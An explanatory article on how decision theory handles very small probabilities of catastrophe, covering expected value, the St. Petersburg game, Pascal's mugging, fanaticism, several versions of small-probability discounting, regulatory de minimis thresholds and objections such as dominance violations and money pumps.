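# Ignoring and Testing Very Small Probabilities of Catastrophe

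## Expected value and very small probabilities

Some possible disasters are very improbable and extremely bad. The usual example is the impact of a large asteroid, and people have made similar claims about pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, has a standard rule for deciding how much to give up to make such a disaster slightly less likely, which is to multiply how bad the disaster would be by how probable it is. This rule works well in ordinary cases, but with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes it leads to conclusions that most people find hard to believe. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the early eighteenth century over whether to accept those conclusions or change the rule. A separate problem is that a probability such as one in a million is hard to check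 when the event has never happened.

Suppose that a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year, and that a government can pay to remove the danger completely. One-millionth of eight billion is 8,000, so by the standard rule removing the danger is worth as much as saving 8,000 people for certain. If the same money would save 5,000 people through hospitals, the government should spend it on removing the danger. If the probability were one in a trillion, removing the danger would be worth only 0.008 of a life, and the government should spend the money on hospitals.

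The figure of 8,000 is an expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, it is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

The term "expected value" is a little misleading, because nobody should expect the payment to save 8,000 people. It will save either eight billion people or none, and almost certainly none, in which case 5,000 people will have died for lack of hospitals.

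People often make sacrifices to guard against unlikely harms. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Kayla, who has a slight cough that is very probably an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19. Her sacrifice very probably achieves nothing, but it can still be the right choice. The same reasoning becomes troubling when far more lives are at stake. Russell cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated how many people might live if humanity settled other galaxies. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives directly. This requires more than 10²⁹ lives to be at stake.

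### Utility, chance and credence

Value measures how good an outcome is, for example in lives saved or years of happy life. Utility is the number that a decision-maker multiplies by the outcome's probability, and it need not rise in proportion to value. Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defense of fanaticism* that utility can be any increasing function of value. It might rise more and more slowly as value grows, or approach an upper limit. Someone who maximises expected utility with an upper limit can therefore turn down gambles that someone who maximises expected value would take.

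"Probability" can mean a chance or a credence. A chance is a probability fixed by how the world works, whatever anyone thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, whose probability of decaying within a year is roughly 0.0004. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. The two can easily differ. Once a fair coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, but a person who has not looked should still have a credence of one half in heads. The probability given for an unprecedented disaster is usually somebody's credence.

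Evidence should change credences, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003),

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

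Suppose an astronomer has a credence of one in a million that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth. A computer check of the orbit gives an alarm for 90% of asteroids that will hit and for 0.09% of those that will miss, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.9 ÷ 0.0009, or 1,000. If the alarm sounds, odds of 1 to 999,999 become odds of 1,000 to 999,999, which is a credence of just under one in a thousand. The credence has risen about a thousandfold, but the asteroid will still very probably miss. If the alarm doesn't sound, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9991, or about a tenth, and the credence falls to about one in ten million. Even evidence that looks dramatic should not change a credence if it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, because its likelihood ratio is then 1.

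### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest puzzle about small probabilities and large prizes needs only a coin. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised it in a letter of 1713, and it takes its name from the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of that result is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible result adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

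(½ × $2) + (¼ × $4) + (⅛ × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so a player who cares only about expected value should pay any finite price for a single game, even though half of all games pay $2 and three quarters pay $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay even $25, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998). A player who paid $25 would profit in only one game out of sixteen.

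Nearly all of the value comes from results that almost never happen. Suppose the casino caps the prize at 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion. The first thirty possible results still add a dollar each, and all the later ones together add one more, so the game's expected value is $31. Removing the cap raises it from $31 to infinity only because of games that begin with thirty tails in a row, which make up fewer than one in a billion games.

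In 1728, the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed a solution based on the idea that an extra coin matters less to a person who already has many. If utility is the square root of the money, the game is worth the same as a sure payment of about $5.83. This solves the original game but not the underlying puzzle, because the casino can raise the prizes until each has twice the utility of the one before. The expected utility is then infinite again, although every prize a player could win is finite, and only a ceiling on utility blocks every version of the game.

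Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argue, as the Stanford entry reports, that the offer has infinite expected value even for a player who doubts that any casino could honour it. If the player has any credence above zero that the offer is genuine, multiplying that credence by infinity still gives infinity.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem also arises without infinite sums. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but it is finite, and a very short computer program could define it.

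That shortness makes the case hard. In the best-known formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program that describes it becomes longer. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is tiny. But adding another arrow hardly lengthens the description while multiplying the number of victims beyond comprehension, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky argued that the opposite possibility, that paying would cause the deaths, would cancel out the threat only if the two probabilities were exactly equal, since any tiny difference between them gets multiplied by the same gigantic number. Yudkowsky had no solution but would still have kept the five dollars. The post presented the case partly as a worry about an AI that reasoned strictly by such formulas and had no instinct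 to dismiss the stranger.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue with smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with far more money. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep a promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. This defence is sensible because bigger promises don't help the mugger if Pascal's credence in them falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows.

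The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal for a definite credence that he has them and will use them as promised. Pascal settles on one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him, and the mugger now offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. He finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. His earlier defence has failed because he named a credence before hearing the size of the prize and then kept to it. He could have lowered it again on hearing the offer, but he would need a reason to think that the mugger's honesty or powers fall off in proportion to the number of days, and no such reason is obvious.

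The story is easy to dismiss because it involves magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents a version without magic. The new mugger asks for a pint of beer, relying on ordinary claims about how large humanity's future could be and on the tiny probability that an everyday action might affect it.

### Fanaticism and the fifty thousand trades

Philosophers call the general thesis behind these cases fanaticism. In Wilkinson's definition, fanaticism is true if, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that

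a probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Russell also states a negative form, which applies more directly to catastrophes. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that suffering the smaller loss for certain is better than facing the larger one with that probability.

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good outcomes can be has to accept the positive form, because any V greater than v ÷ ε satisfies it. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives would have to offer more than 5 quadrillion lives to outweigh saving 5,000 for certain. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a starker example, in which a donor can save one life for certain or take a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation. If value were limited, so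 that nothing could be more than a million times as good as v, no prize with a probability below one in a million could beat a certain v.

Fanaticism implies only that, however small the probability, some prize would be large enough to justify acting on it. It leaves open whether any real prize is that large, and whether the mugger should get the wallet. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still think that eight billion lives justify the expense of preventing the one-in-a-million disaster, as long as they hold that no stakes would be high enough at some far smaller probability.

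One argument for fanaticism does not assume expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person agrees. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and the two of them make 50,000 swaps in all.

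| Swaps made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under one half |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person dies that night, as anyone would have predicted. Yet it is hard to say which swap was a mistake, because each one offered ten times as much life for a small increase in risk.

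The argument needs two premises. One is that a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. The other is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Multiplying a probability by 0.999 enough times brings it below any given positive number, so a long enough series of improvements leads from any sure thing to a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of winning. By transitivity, the gamble is better than the sure thing. This conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness".

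To avoid the conclusion, a person must give up one of the premises. Few philosophers want to give up transitivity. Denying the other premise means accepting what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, the view that somewhere along a series like the devil's, a person should refuse a swap even if the new ticket offered a trillion times as many years, or any other finite number. A person would refuse such a swap if they put a ceiling on value or followed Bradley Monton's rule of treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Either way, the refusal has to come at some particular point in the series, and no natural boundary between high and low probabilities determines where.

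The series also works with losses. It starts with a certain heavy loss, and each step makes the loss ten times worse and 0.1% less probable. If every step is a change for the worse, a person should accept the certain loss to avoid a chance below 1 in 10²¹ of the final one. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend here, because additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

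### Three questions about an improbable catastrophe

When someone claims that a very improbable catastrophe should still govern what we do, we can ask how probable it is, whether a probability that small should affect the decision, and whether anyone can test the estimate. Answering one of these questions need not settle the others.

The devil's customer knows every probability exactly, so the only difficulty is deciding which swap to refuse. Bostrom's Pascal has the further problem that he came up with his probability of one in 10 quadrillion because the mugger pressed him for a number.

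The size of a probability also does not determine whether anyone can test it. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. People can check that figure without waiting for twenty heads, because a few thousand tosses are enough to test the assumptions that the coin is fair and that one toss does not influence the next. A large estimate can also be hard to test. Many published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are 1% or more, and there are no past cases to count.

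## The rule of ignoring small probabilities

A person could refuse the devil's later swaps, and keep their wallet from the mugger, by treating every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this rule five months after he raised the St. Petersburg puzzle, in a letter dated 20 February 1714 from his correspondence with Montmort (translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes him as saying that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even where they add greatly to the expected value. Philosophers now call the rule small-probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting.

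The idea goes back to the work of his uncle Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory. Jacob called something morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no larger than that difference. Neugebauer writes in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Jacob wanted magistrates to fix the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge could not favour one side. Courts have to reach verdicts without conclusive proof, so they need some such limit whatever the right theory of choice is.

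In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that everyone may disregard any probability of 1/10,000 or less. He reasoned that the odds in mortality tables against a 56-year-old man dying within the next 24 hours were 10,189 to 1, and that a man of that age who feels healthy gives the possibility no thought. The mathematician Condorcet reasoned in a similar way but chose 1/144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37.

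The French mathematician Émile Borel lowered the threshold for questions that concern more of the world. For one person he set it at one in a million, roughly a Parisian's risk of dying in a traffic accident on a given day. He divided this by a billion to allow for the number of people on Earth, which gave one in 10¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale, and he put the threshold for the whole cosmos at one in 10⁵⁰. Under Buffon's figure, a government could disregard a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all eight billion people, an expected loss of 800,000 lives, but under Borel's terrestrial figure it could not.

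Buffon infers that people can reasonably ignore a risk from the fact that they do ignore it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this inference needs the further premise that everyday reactions to risk are rational. His figure also depends on his choice of a single day. The same man has about a 3.5% chance of dying within the year, and he may well take that risk seriously enough to have made a will.

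Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. In the first experiment, adding prizes for runs longer than six tails did not change what people offered. In follow-up experiments, people neglected even prizes with a probability just below 1/16. If this everyday neglect set the standard for which risks people may ignore, they could ignore a disaster with a probability of about 1/16.

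### Two modern arguments

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued for ignoring small probabilities without appealing to people's habits. Decision theory already has a rule that people should ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith held that no rule of this kind can require infinite precision, much as nobody can require a carpenter to cut a plank to exactly two metres. He concluded that every lottery must have a probability threshold above zero, and that a rational person need not consider outcomes below it. The threshold can differ between lotteries, so the rule does not permit someone to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers one after another.

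This argument may be too weak for a critic of fanaticism. It shows at most that some tolerance exists, which might be far smaller than one in a million. It also implies only that people may ignore small probabilities, not that they must, so a person who pays a fortune for the St. Petersburg game is not being irrational. Kosonen adds that Smith leaves room for exempting lotteries with finitely many outcomes, such as Pascal's mugging.

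Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) makes the rule a requirement, whatever the stakes. He argues from the fact that a person lives only once. A common defence of expected value is that, over enough similar gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to it. But Pascal's credence in the mugger was one in 10 quadrillion, so he would need about 10 quadrillion such deals before he could count on one paying off, and a life of eighty years has fewer than 30,000 days. Someone who accepts every such offer will very probably end up, in Monton's words, "poor and on death's door".

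The argument removes one reason for paying the mugger, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be. People also get few chances at one-in-a-thousand gambles, some of which are worth taking. It is also unclear how an argument about one life applies to public decisions. A government that sets safety rules for millions of people can rely on averages that no individual could rely on alone, but it can't do this for human extinction, which could happen only once.

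Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. His is about one in 2 quadrillion, close to the probability of fifty tails in a row, and high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger. Kosonen finds a personal threshold more plausible for a person's own preferences than for ethics, where the question is which prospects really are better or worse.

Any threshold above zero gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value. With a threshold of 10⁻³⁰, the player still counts the possibility that the first heads comes on toss 99, which has a probability of 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The probability for toss 100 is about 0.8 × 10⁻³⁰, so the player ignores that result and every later one. Each of the 99 remaining results adds $1 to the expected value, so the game is worth $99. Monton's threshold makes it worth about $50, and Buffon's about $13.

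The price changes slowly because each halving of the threshold adds only a dollar. But when there is a single large stake, the choice of threshold can determine whether the risk counts at all. Someone who uses Monton's threshold would count a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction in full, while someone who uses Buffon's would ignore it.

### Four versions of the rule

So far the rule leaves open what the small probabilities are probabilities of. Kosonen distinguishes several answers, which can give very different results for the same gamble. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, and a player draws one at random:

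- 500 white balls pay nothing.
- 480 green balls pay $10.
- 6 red balls and 6 blue balls pay $1,000.
- 8 gold balls pay $10,000.

The expected value of a draw is $96.80, and $80 of that comes from the gold balls. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses a threshold of 1%, which is far higher than anyone would recommend.

Naive discounting means ignoring every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. The player leaves out the $10,000 prize, which has a probability of 0.8%, and scales up the other probabilities proportionally so that they add up to one. This amounts to drawing from the other 992 balls, and a draw is worth $16.94.

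In state discounting, the player ignores improbable states of the world (ways things could turn out), whatever they pay. If each colour counts as a state, red and blue each have a probability of 0.6%. The player therefore ignores both, along with gold, even though red and blue together give a 1.2% chance of the $1,000 prize. Only white and green remain, and the value falls to $4.90.

Stochastic discounting adds up the value in steps. The player has a 50% chance of winning at least $10, which contributes $5. There is a 2% chance of winning at least $1,000, and the extra $990 contributes $19.80. The chance of winning at least $10,000 is below the threshold, so the player stops there and counts the gold balls as if they paid $1,000. The total is $24.80.

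In tail discounting, which Kosonen credits to Beckstead and Thomas, the player lines up the balls from worst to best and removes 1% from each end. This takes away ten white balls from the bottom, and eight gold balls and two $1,000 balls from the top. The remaining 980 balls average $15.10.

| Version | What the player leaves out | Value of a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nothing | $96.80 |
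| Naive discounting | The $10,000 prize | $16.94 |
| State discounting | Red, blue and gold balls | $4.90 |
| Stochastic discounting | The part of any prize above $1,000 | $24.80 |
| Tail discounting | The best 1% and the worst 1% of balls | $15.10 |

Stochastic discounting also needs a starting point from which to count gains and losses. Kosonen gives the case of a person with $2,000 and a threshold of 2%, who can take $1 for certain or accept a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If they measure changes from what they have now, the loss is too improbable to count and they should gamble. If they measure their final wealth from zero, they are certain to have at least $1,000 even after the loss, so the loss counts and they should take the dollar. With the second method, a tiny probability of a huge loss can still determine a choice, which the rule was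 supposed to prevent.

State discounting fits the common thought that one's own contribution is too unlikely to matter. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen divides the future into three states: a catastrophe happens whatever a person does, it doesn't happen whatever they do, or their action decides whether it happens. If the last state is improbable enough, the person ignores it and does nothing. But suppose an asteroid is approaching and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Firing would leave each operator slightly worse off, but together the systems would probably succeed. If every operator ignores the state in which their own shot makes the difference, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

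### How finely to divide the outcomes

Now suppose someone writes a different number on each ball in the urn. The prizes are the same, but each numbered ball has only a 0.1% chance of being drawn. A player who uses naive discounting and treats each ball as an outcome has to ignore every possible result, which leaves nothing from which to calculate a value. The same thing can happen with much lower thresholds, because every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

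Whether a danger can be ignored can also depend on how outcomes are divided. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers a householder who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the householder must take account of "asbestos dust". But if the same danger is listed as "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust", each has a probability of one in 20,000, and the householder may ignore both.

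Kosonen considers repairing the rule by counting two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. The blue and brown dust then count as one outcome, and the numbers on the balls no longer matter. This repair fails if every outcome has a slightly different value. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, since the worst result is losing a dollar, but every possible payment is improbable enough to ignore. Lowering the threshold would solve the problem for this game, but not for an idealised dart that can land on any of infinitely many points, each worth a different amount, because every point has a probability of zero.

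The problem is especially serious for catastrophes, which could happen at many different times. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if the risk were spread evenly, the probability in each hour would be about 1 in 26 million. That is far below Buffon's threshold, and dividing the century into small enough fractions of a second would bring the probability for each fraction below Monton's too. Grouping outcomes by value may not combine these times into a single outcome, because each extra moment before the catastrophe might add a little value to the world.

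Tail discounting avoids this problem because the player ranks outcomes by value before cutting anything. If one outcome is divided into a thousand equally good parts, they all share the same place in the ranking and have the same total probability as before. Parts whose values differ slightly still stay close together. Whether an extinction in a particular hour is ignored depends on the total probability of everything at least as bad, which a finer description doesn't change. In Pruss's game, a player who removes the highest and lowest payments still has nearly all of the others to average. Pruss's own version replaces the extreme payments with the values at the cut-offs instead of removing them. Stochastic discounting also avoids the problem, since it too uses the probability of doing at least as well or as badly as a given level.

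Someone who uses tail discounting may still have to take a very improbable catastrophe seriously. Kosonen points out that human extinction is not at the extreme end of the ranking if a still worse future, such as one full of suffering, is probable enough. Similarly, a person who already has a real hope of an equally good afterlife cannot dismiss the mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days as an extreme outcome, so they might still have to pay. Tail discounting solves the problem of dividing outcomes, but it leaves its users open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

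### Thresholds in regulation

Regulators also use thresholds, under the name of de minimis risk, which comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. As Martin Smith describes the practice, they dismiss a policy's possible harms that have a risk below the threshold and fully analyze the others to see whether they can reduce them.

The best-known figure is a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute offered one in 100 million as an example of "virtual safety" when testing substances that might cause cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed that level in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in food, but settled on one in a million in 1977.

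Some writers on risk would ignore probabilities below one fixed threshold for all hazards, and others would compare each hazard with similar everyday risks. Critics object that a fixed threshold is arbitrary, that everyday risks vary from place to place, and that people do not always ignore them.

The one-in-a-million figure also describes the risk to one exposed person. If 200 million people ran that risk independently, we would expect about 200 to develop cancer. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills all 200 million would give each person the same risk and the same expected number of victims, but either all of them would die or none would. A regulator who thinks the first risk is too small to control has not shown that the second is too.

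### Ignoring abnormal states instead

Martin Smith thinks a probability threshold is the wrong tool. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although the drive has a tiny chance of killing somebody. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive. A person who ignores improbable outcomes would then have to treat the two alike, and choose the lottery if it made the painkillers slightly cheaper.

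Smith's explanation is that a death on the drive would be abnormal. It would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing or a pedestrian running into the road. Drawing the marked ticket would not, because some ticket had to come up and it could as easily be that one as any other. He therefore proposes that people may ignore states that are sufficiently abnormal given their evidence. They score each state by how much explanation it would need, leave out those with scores above a threshold, and calculate expected utility from the rest. Smith calls this normic de minimis expected utility theory. The theory permits people to ignore abnormal states but does not require it, so they may still maximise ordinary expected utility.

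The rule avoids the asbestos problem because of how the scores combine. In the ranking system that Smith uses, "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if A and B are each abnormal enough to ignore, "A or B" is too, whereas small probabilities can add up to a large one. In the urn, every ball is equally normal, so the player ignores nothing and a draw is worth the full $96.80. The rule also seems to leave the St. Petersburg game with its infinite value, because a long run of tails from a fair coin needs no more explanation than any other sequence.

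Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to the rule, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that the rule can permit a dominated option, meaning one that is never better than another and sometimes worse, if the two differ only in a state that the person ignores. Smith replies that people could break such ties using ordinary expected utility.

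Another objection is that the rule lets people ignore dangers they could easily deal with. Diabetes is physiologically abnormal but treatable, and Lyme disease may have no symptoms in its early stages. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. After a tick bite or a rash, Lyme disease would need much less explanation, and the person might then have to consider it. Someone who has no symptoms or known bite and is deciding whether to book a holiday seems entitled to ignore it.

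The remaining objection is that some abnormal possibilities are too severe to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith disputes the example because, if we know only that the average level is low, a high reading does not call for special explanation, although it would if the materials had already passed thorough tests. But he accepts that his rule can permit people to ignore some extremely severe possibilities, and he thinks this is correct. He imagines a shopper choosing between two grocers, where the route to one has a slightly higher chance of a collision with a diplomat's car. The collision would wreck urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. If the shopper includes that possibility, it could outweigh the distance and the prices, which should decide the choice.

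The grocery case is persuasive partly because the chain of events is so far-fetched. But Smith's threshold depends only on abnormality, so it could also cover a danger that is fairly probable. An explosion at a well-run chemical plant needs a special explanation, such as a failed valve and a switched-off alarm. If that puts the explosion above the threshold, the rule would let the plant's managers ignore it even at a probability of 1%.

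## Objections to ignoring small probabilities

Most objections to discounting small probabilities start from a principle of rational choice that nearly everyone accepts, then describe a person who violates it by ignoring something improbable. Defenders of discounting usually respond by refining their rule. Some instead argue that the principle is less well supported than it seems, or that fanatics violate it too.

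### Dominance

Someone who ignores small probabilities may fail to prefer an option that dominates another, being sometimes better and never worse, which seems plainly irrational. Suppose two asteroid defences cost the same and work equally well, but one would also stop a type of comet that has a one-in-a-billion chance of arriving. A government that treats this chance as zero has no reason to prefer the better defence. Similarly, Kosonen points out that some versions of the rule to ignore small probabilities make a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize no better than no ticket.

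Letting the ignored outcomes break ties would resolve the comet case. The government would find the defences equal without the comet, then choose the one that stops it. Kosonen argues that versions of discounting repaired this way still violate dominance in more complicated cases. One example uses an urn of 1,000 balls and a threshold of 1%. In the plain game, 400 balls pay nothing and 600 pay $10, so a draw is worth $6. In the improved game, the same 400 balls pay nothing, but the other 600 pay $10.01, $10.02 and so on up to $16. The improved game dominates the plain one, yet each of its prizes has a probability of only 0.1%. Naive discounting drops every outcome below the threshold, which leaves only the blank balls and makes the improved game worth nothing. The player therefore prefers the plain game by $6, and there is no tie for the ignored prizes to break.

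Tail discounting removes only the best and worst 1% of balls, and it ranks these games correctly, valuing the improved one at $7.80 and the plain one at $6.02. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) that if two options differ only in the parts that tail discounting removes, a tie-break restores dominance. The objection therefore works against the simplest versions of the rule but not all of them.

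In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs argued that Nicholas Smith's version of ignoring small probabilities must either violate dominance reasoning or permit people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A roulette wheel with a million slots can illustrate how small risks build up. Each slot has a button that pays one cent when pressed, but the player will die if the ball lands in a slot whose button they pressed. A player who ignores one-in-a-million risks has a reason to press each button, and if they press them all before the wheel spins, they earn $10,000 and are certain to die.

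Smith's thresholds apply to whole lotteries, so he could say the player should treat the million buttons as a single lottery. He would then need to explain which choices belong together. In his published reply to Isaacs, Smith questioned whether his view has this implication, which depends on whether infinite decisions are legitimate. He also argued that the implication would not be undesirable.

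### The Independence Money Pump

A person who ignores small probabilities may also pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen considers one series of trades especially hard for the rule. It exploits a violation of Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold can violate the axiom because a 10% chance of a gamble makes each of the gamble's probabilities ten times smaller, and some of them may then fall below the threshold.

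Suppose that a player has a threshold of 1%, and looks ahead to what they will do later.

1. The player holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10,000, which they value at about $1,000.
2. A trader announces that if the ticket wins, the player may swap the $10,000 for a 5% chance of $1 million.
3. The player realises that they would accept. By then the 5% chance would be above the threshold and worth about $50,000.
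4. At present, however, the ticket followed by the swap amounts to a 0.5% chance of $1 million. This is below the threshold, so the player counts it as worth nothing.
5. The trader offers to cancel the swap for $100. The player pays, because a ticket worth about $1,000 is still a bargain at that price.

The player now has the same ticket and $100 less, whether or not the ticket wins. They could have kept both the ticket and the $100 by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap.

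One proposal is to ignore only what people know will not happen, instead of everything below a probability threshold, but it faces the same problem. Kosonen imagines someone who knows that they have not guessed all seven numbers in a lottery, but does not know that they have guessed fewer than five. They hold a ticket that pays a modest prize for five correct numbers. If it wins, they can swap it for a ticket that pays a great prize for all seven. After learning that five are right, they would no longer know that the other two are wrong, so they would swap. Before learning this, however, they regard the seven-number ticket as worthless, so they will pay to prevent the offer. They could avoid this problem if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it, but this principle is controversial.

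The player could instead decide at the start to refuse the swap and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. This saves the $100, but the player's earlier decision then requires them to turn down a gamble they now rationally prefer. Tarsney doubts that past decisions have that kind of authority.

Whether the pump proves the rule irrational depends on whether a rational person must be immune to every such series. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends arguments of this kind for axioms such as Independence and transitivity. But these arguments give little support to fanaticism, because fanatics can be money-pumped too. Kosonen describes a pump that uses a St. Petersburg game with one extra happy life added to every prize. Once the prize is known, a fanatic will pay $100 to exchange it for a new, ordinary St. Petersburg game, because any finite prize is worse than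 a game of infinite expected value. The fanatic foresees this and knows that the ordinary game is worse than the improved one, so they pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although they could have refused it for free. The discounter is more exposed in practice, because the pump against small-probability discounting needs only a ticket and a swap, while Kosonen's needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes.

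### Cibinel's dilemma

In some gambles every outcome is improbable, and nobody can sensibly ignore them all, so the rule needs a procedure for choosing which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure either leads to verdicts as fanatical as those the rule was meant to prevent or produces cyclic preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C.

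Tail discounting can be fanatical about small changes in a large probability. Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of a future with 10¹⁵ happy lives. One programme would raise this chance by one in a trillion, and another would save 900 lives for certain. Tail discounting ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and removes only the two ends. The change in probability falls in the middle, so a person who uses tail discounting counts it as worth at least 1,000 lives and chooses it over saving the 900. Tarsney makes the general point about tail discounting and adds that real choices usually have this form. For example, a voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and a single vote raises it slightly.

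To avoid that verdict, a person could ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. Tarsney shows that this leads to cycles. For example, suppose a lottery draws one of 100 numbers, each with a $100 prize, and a player ignores any change that affects only one number. A trader offers to add $1 to every prize and take $100 off the prize for number 1. The player accepts because the other 99 prizes go up. The trader then makes the same offer with number 2, number 3 and so on. After 100 trades, each prize has gained $100 and lost $100, so the player is back to the original lottery, despite seeing every trade as an improvement. If the trader had charged 50 cents a trade, the player would be $50 poorer.

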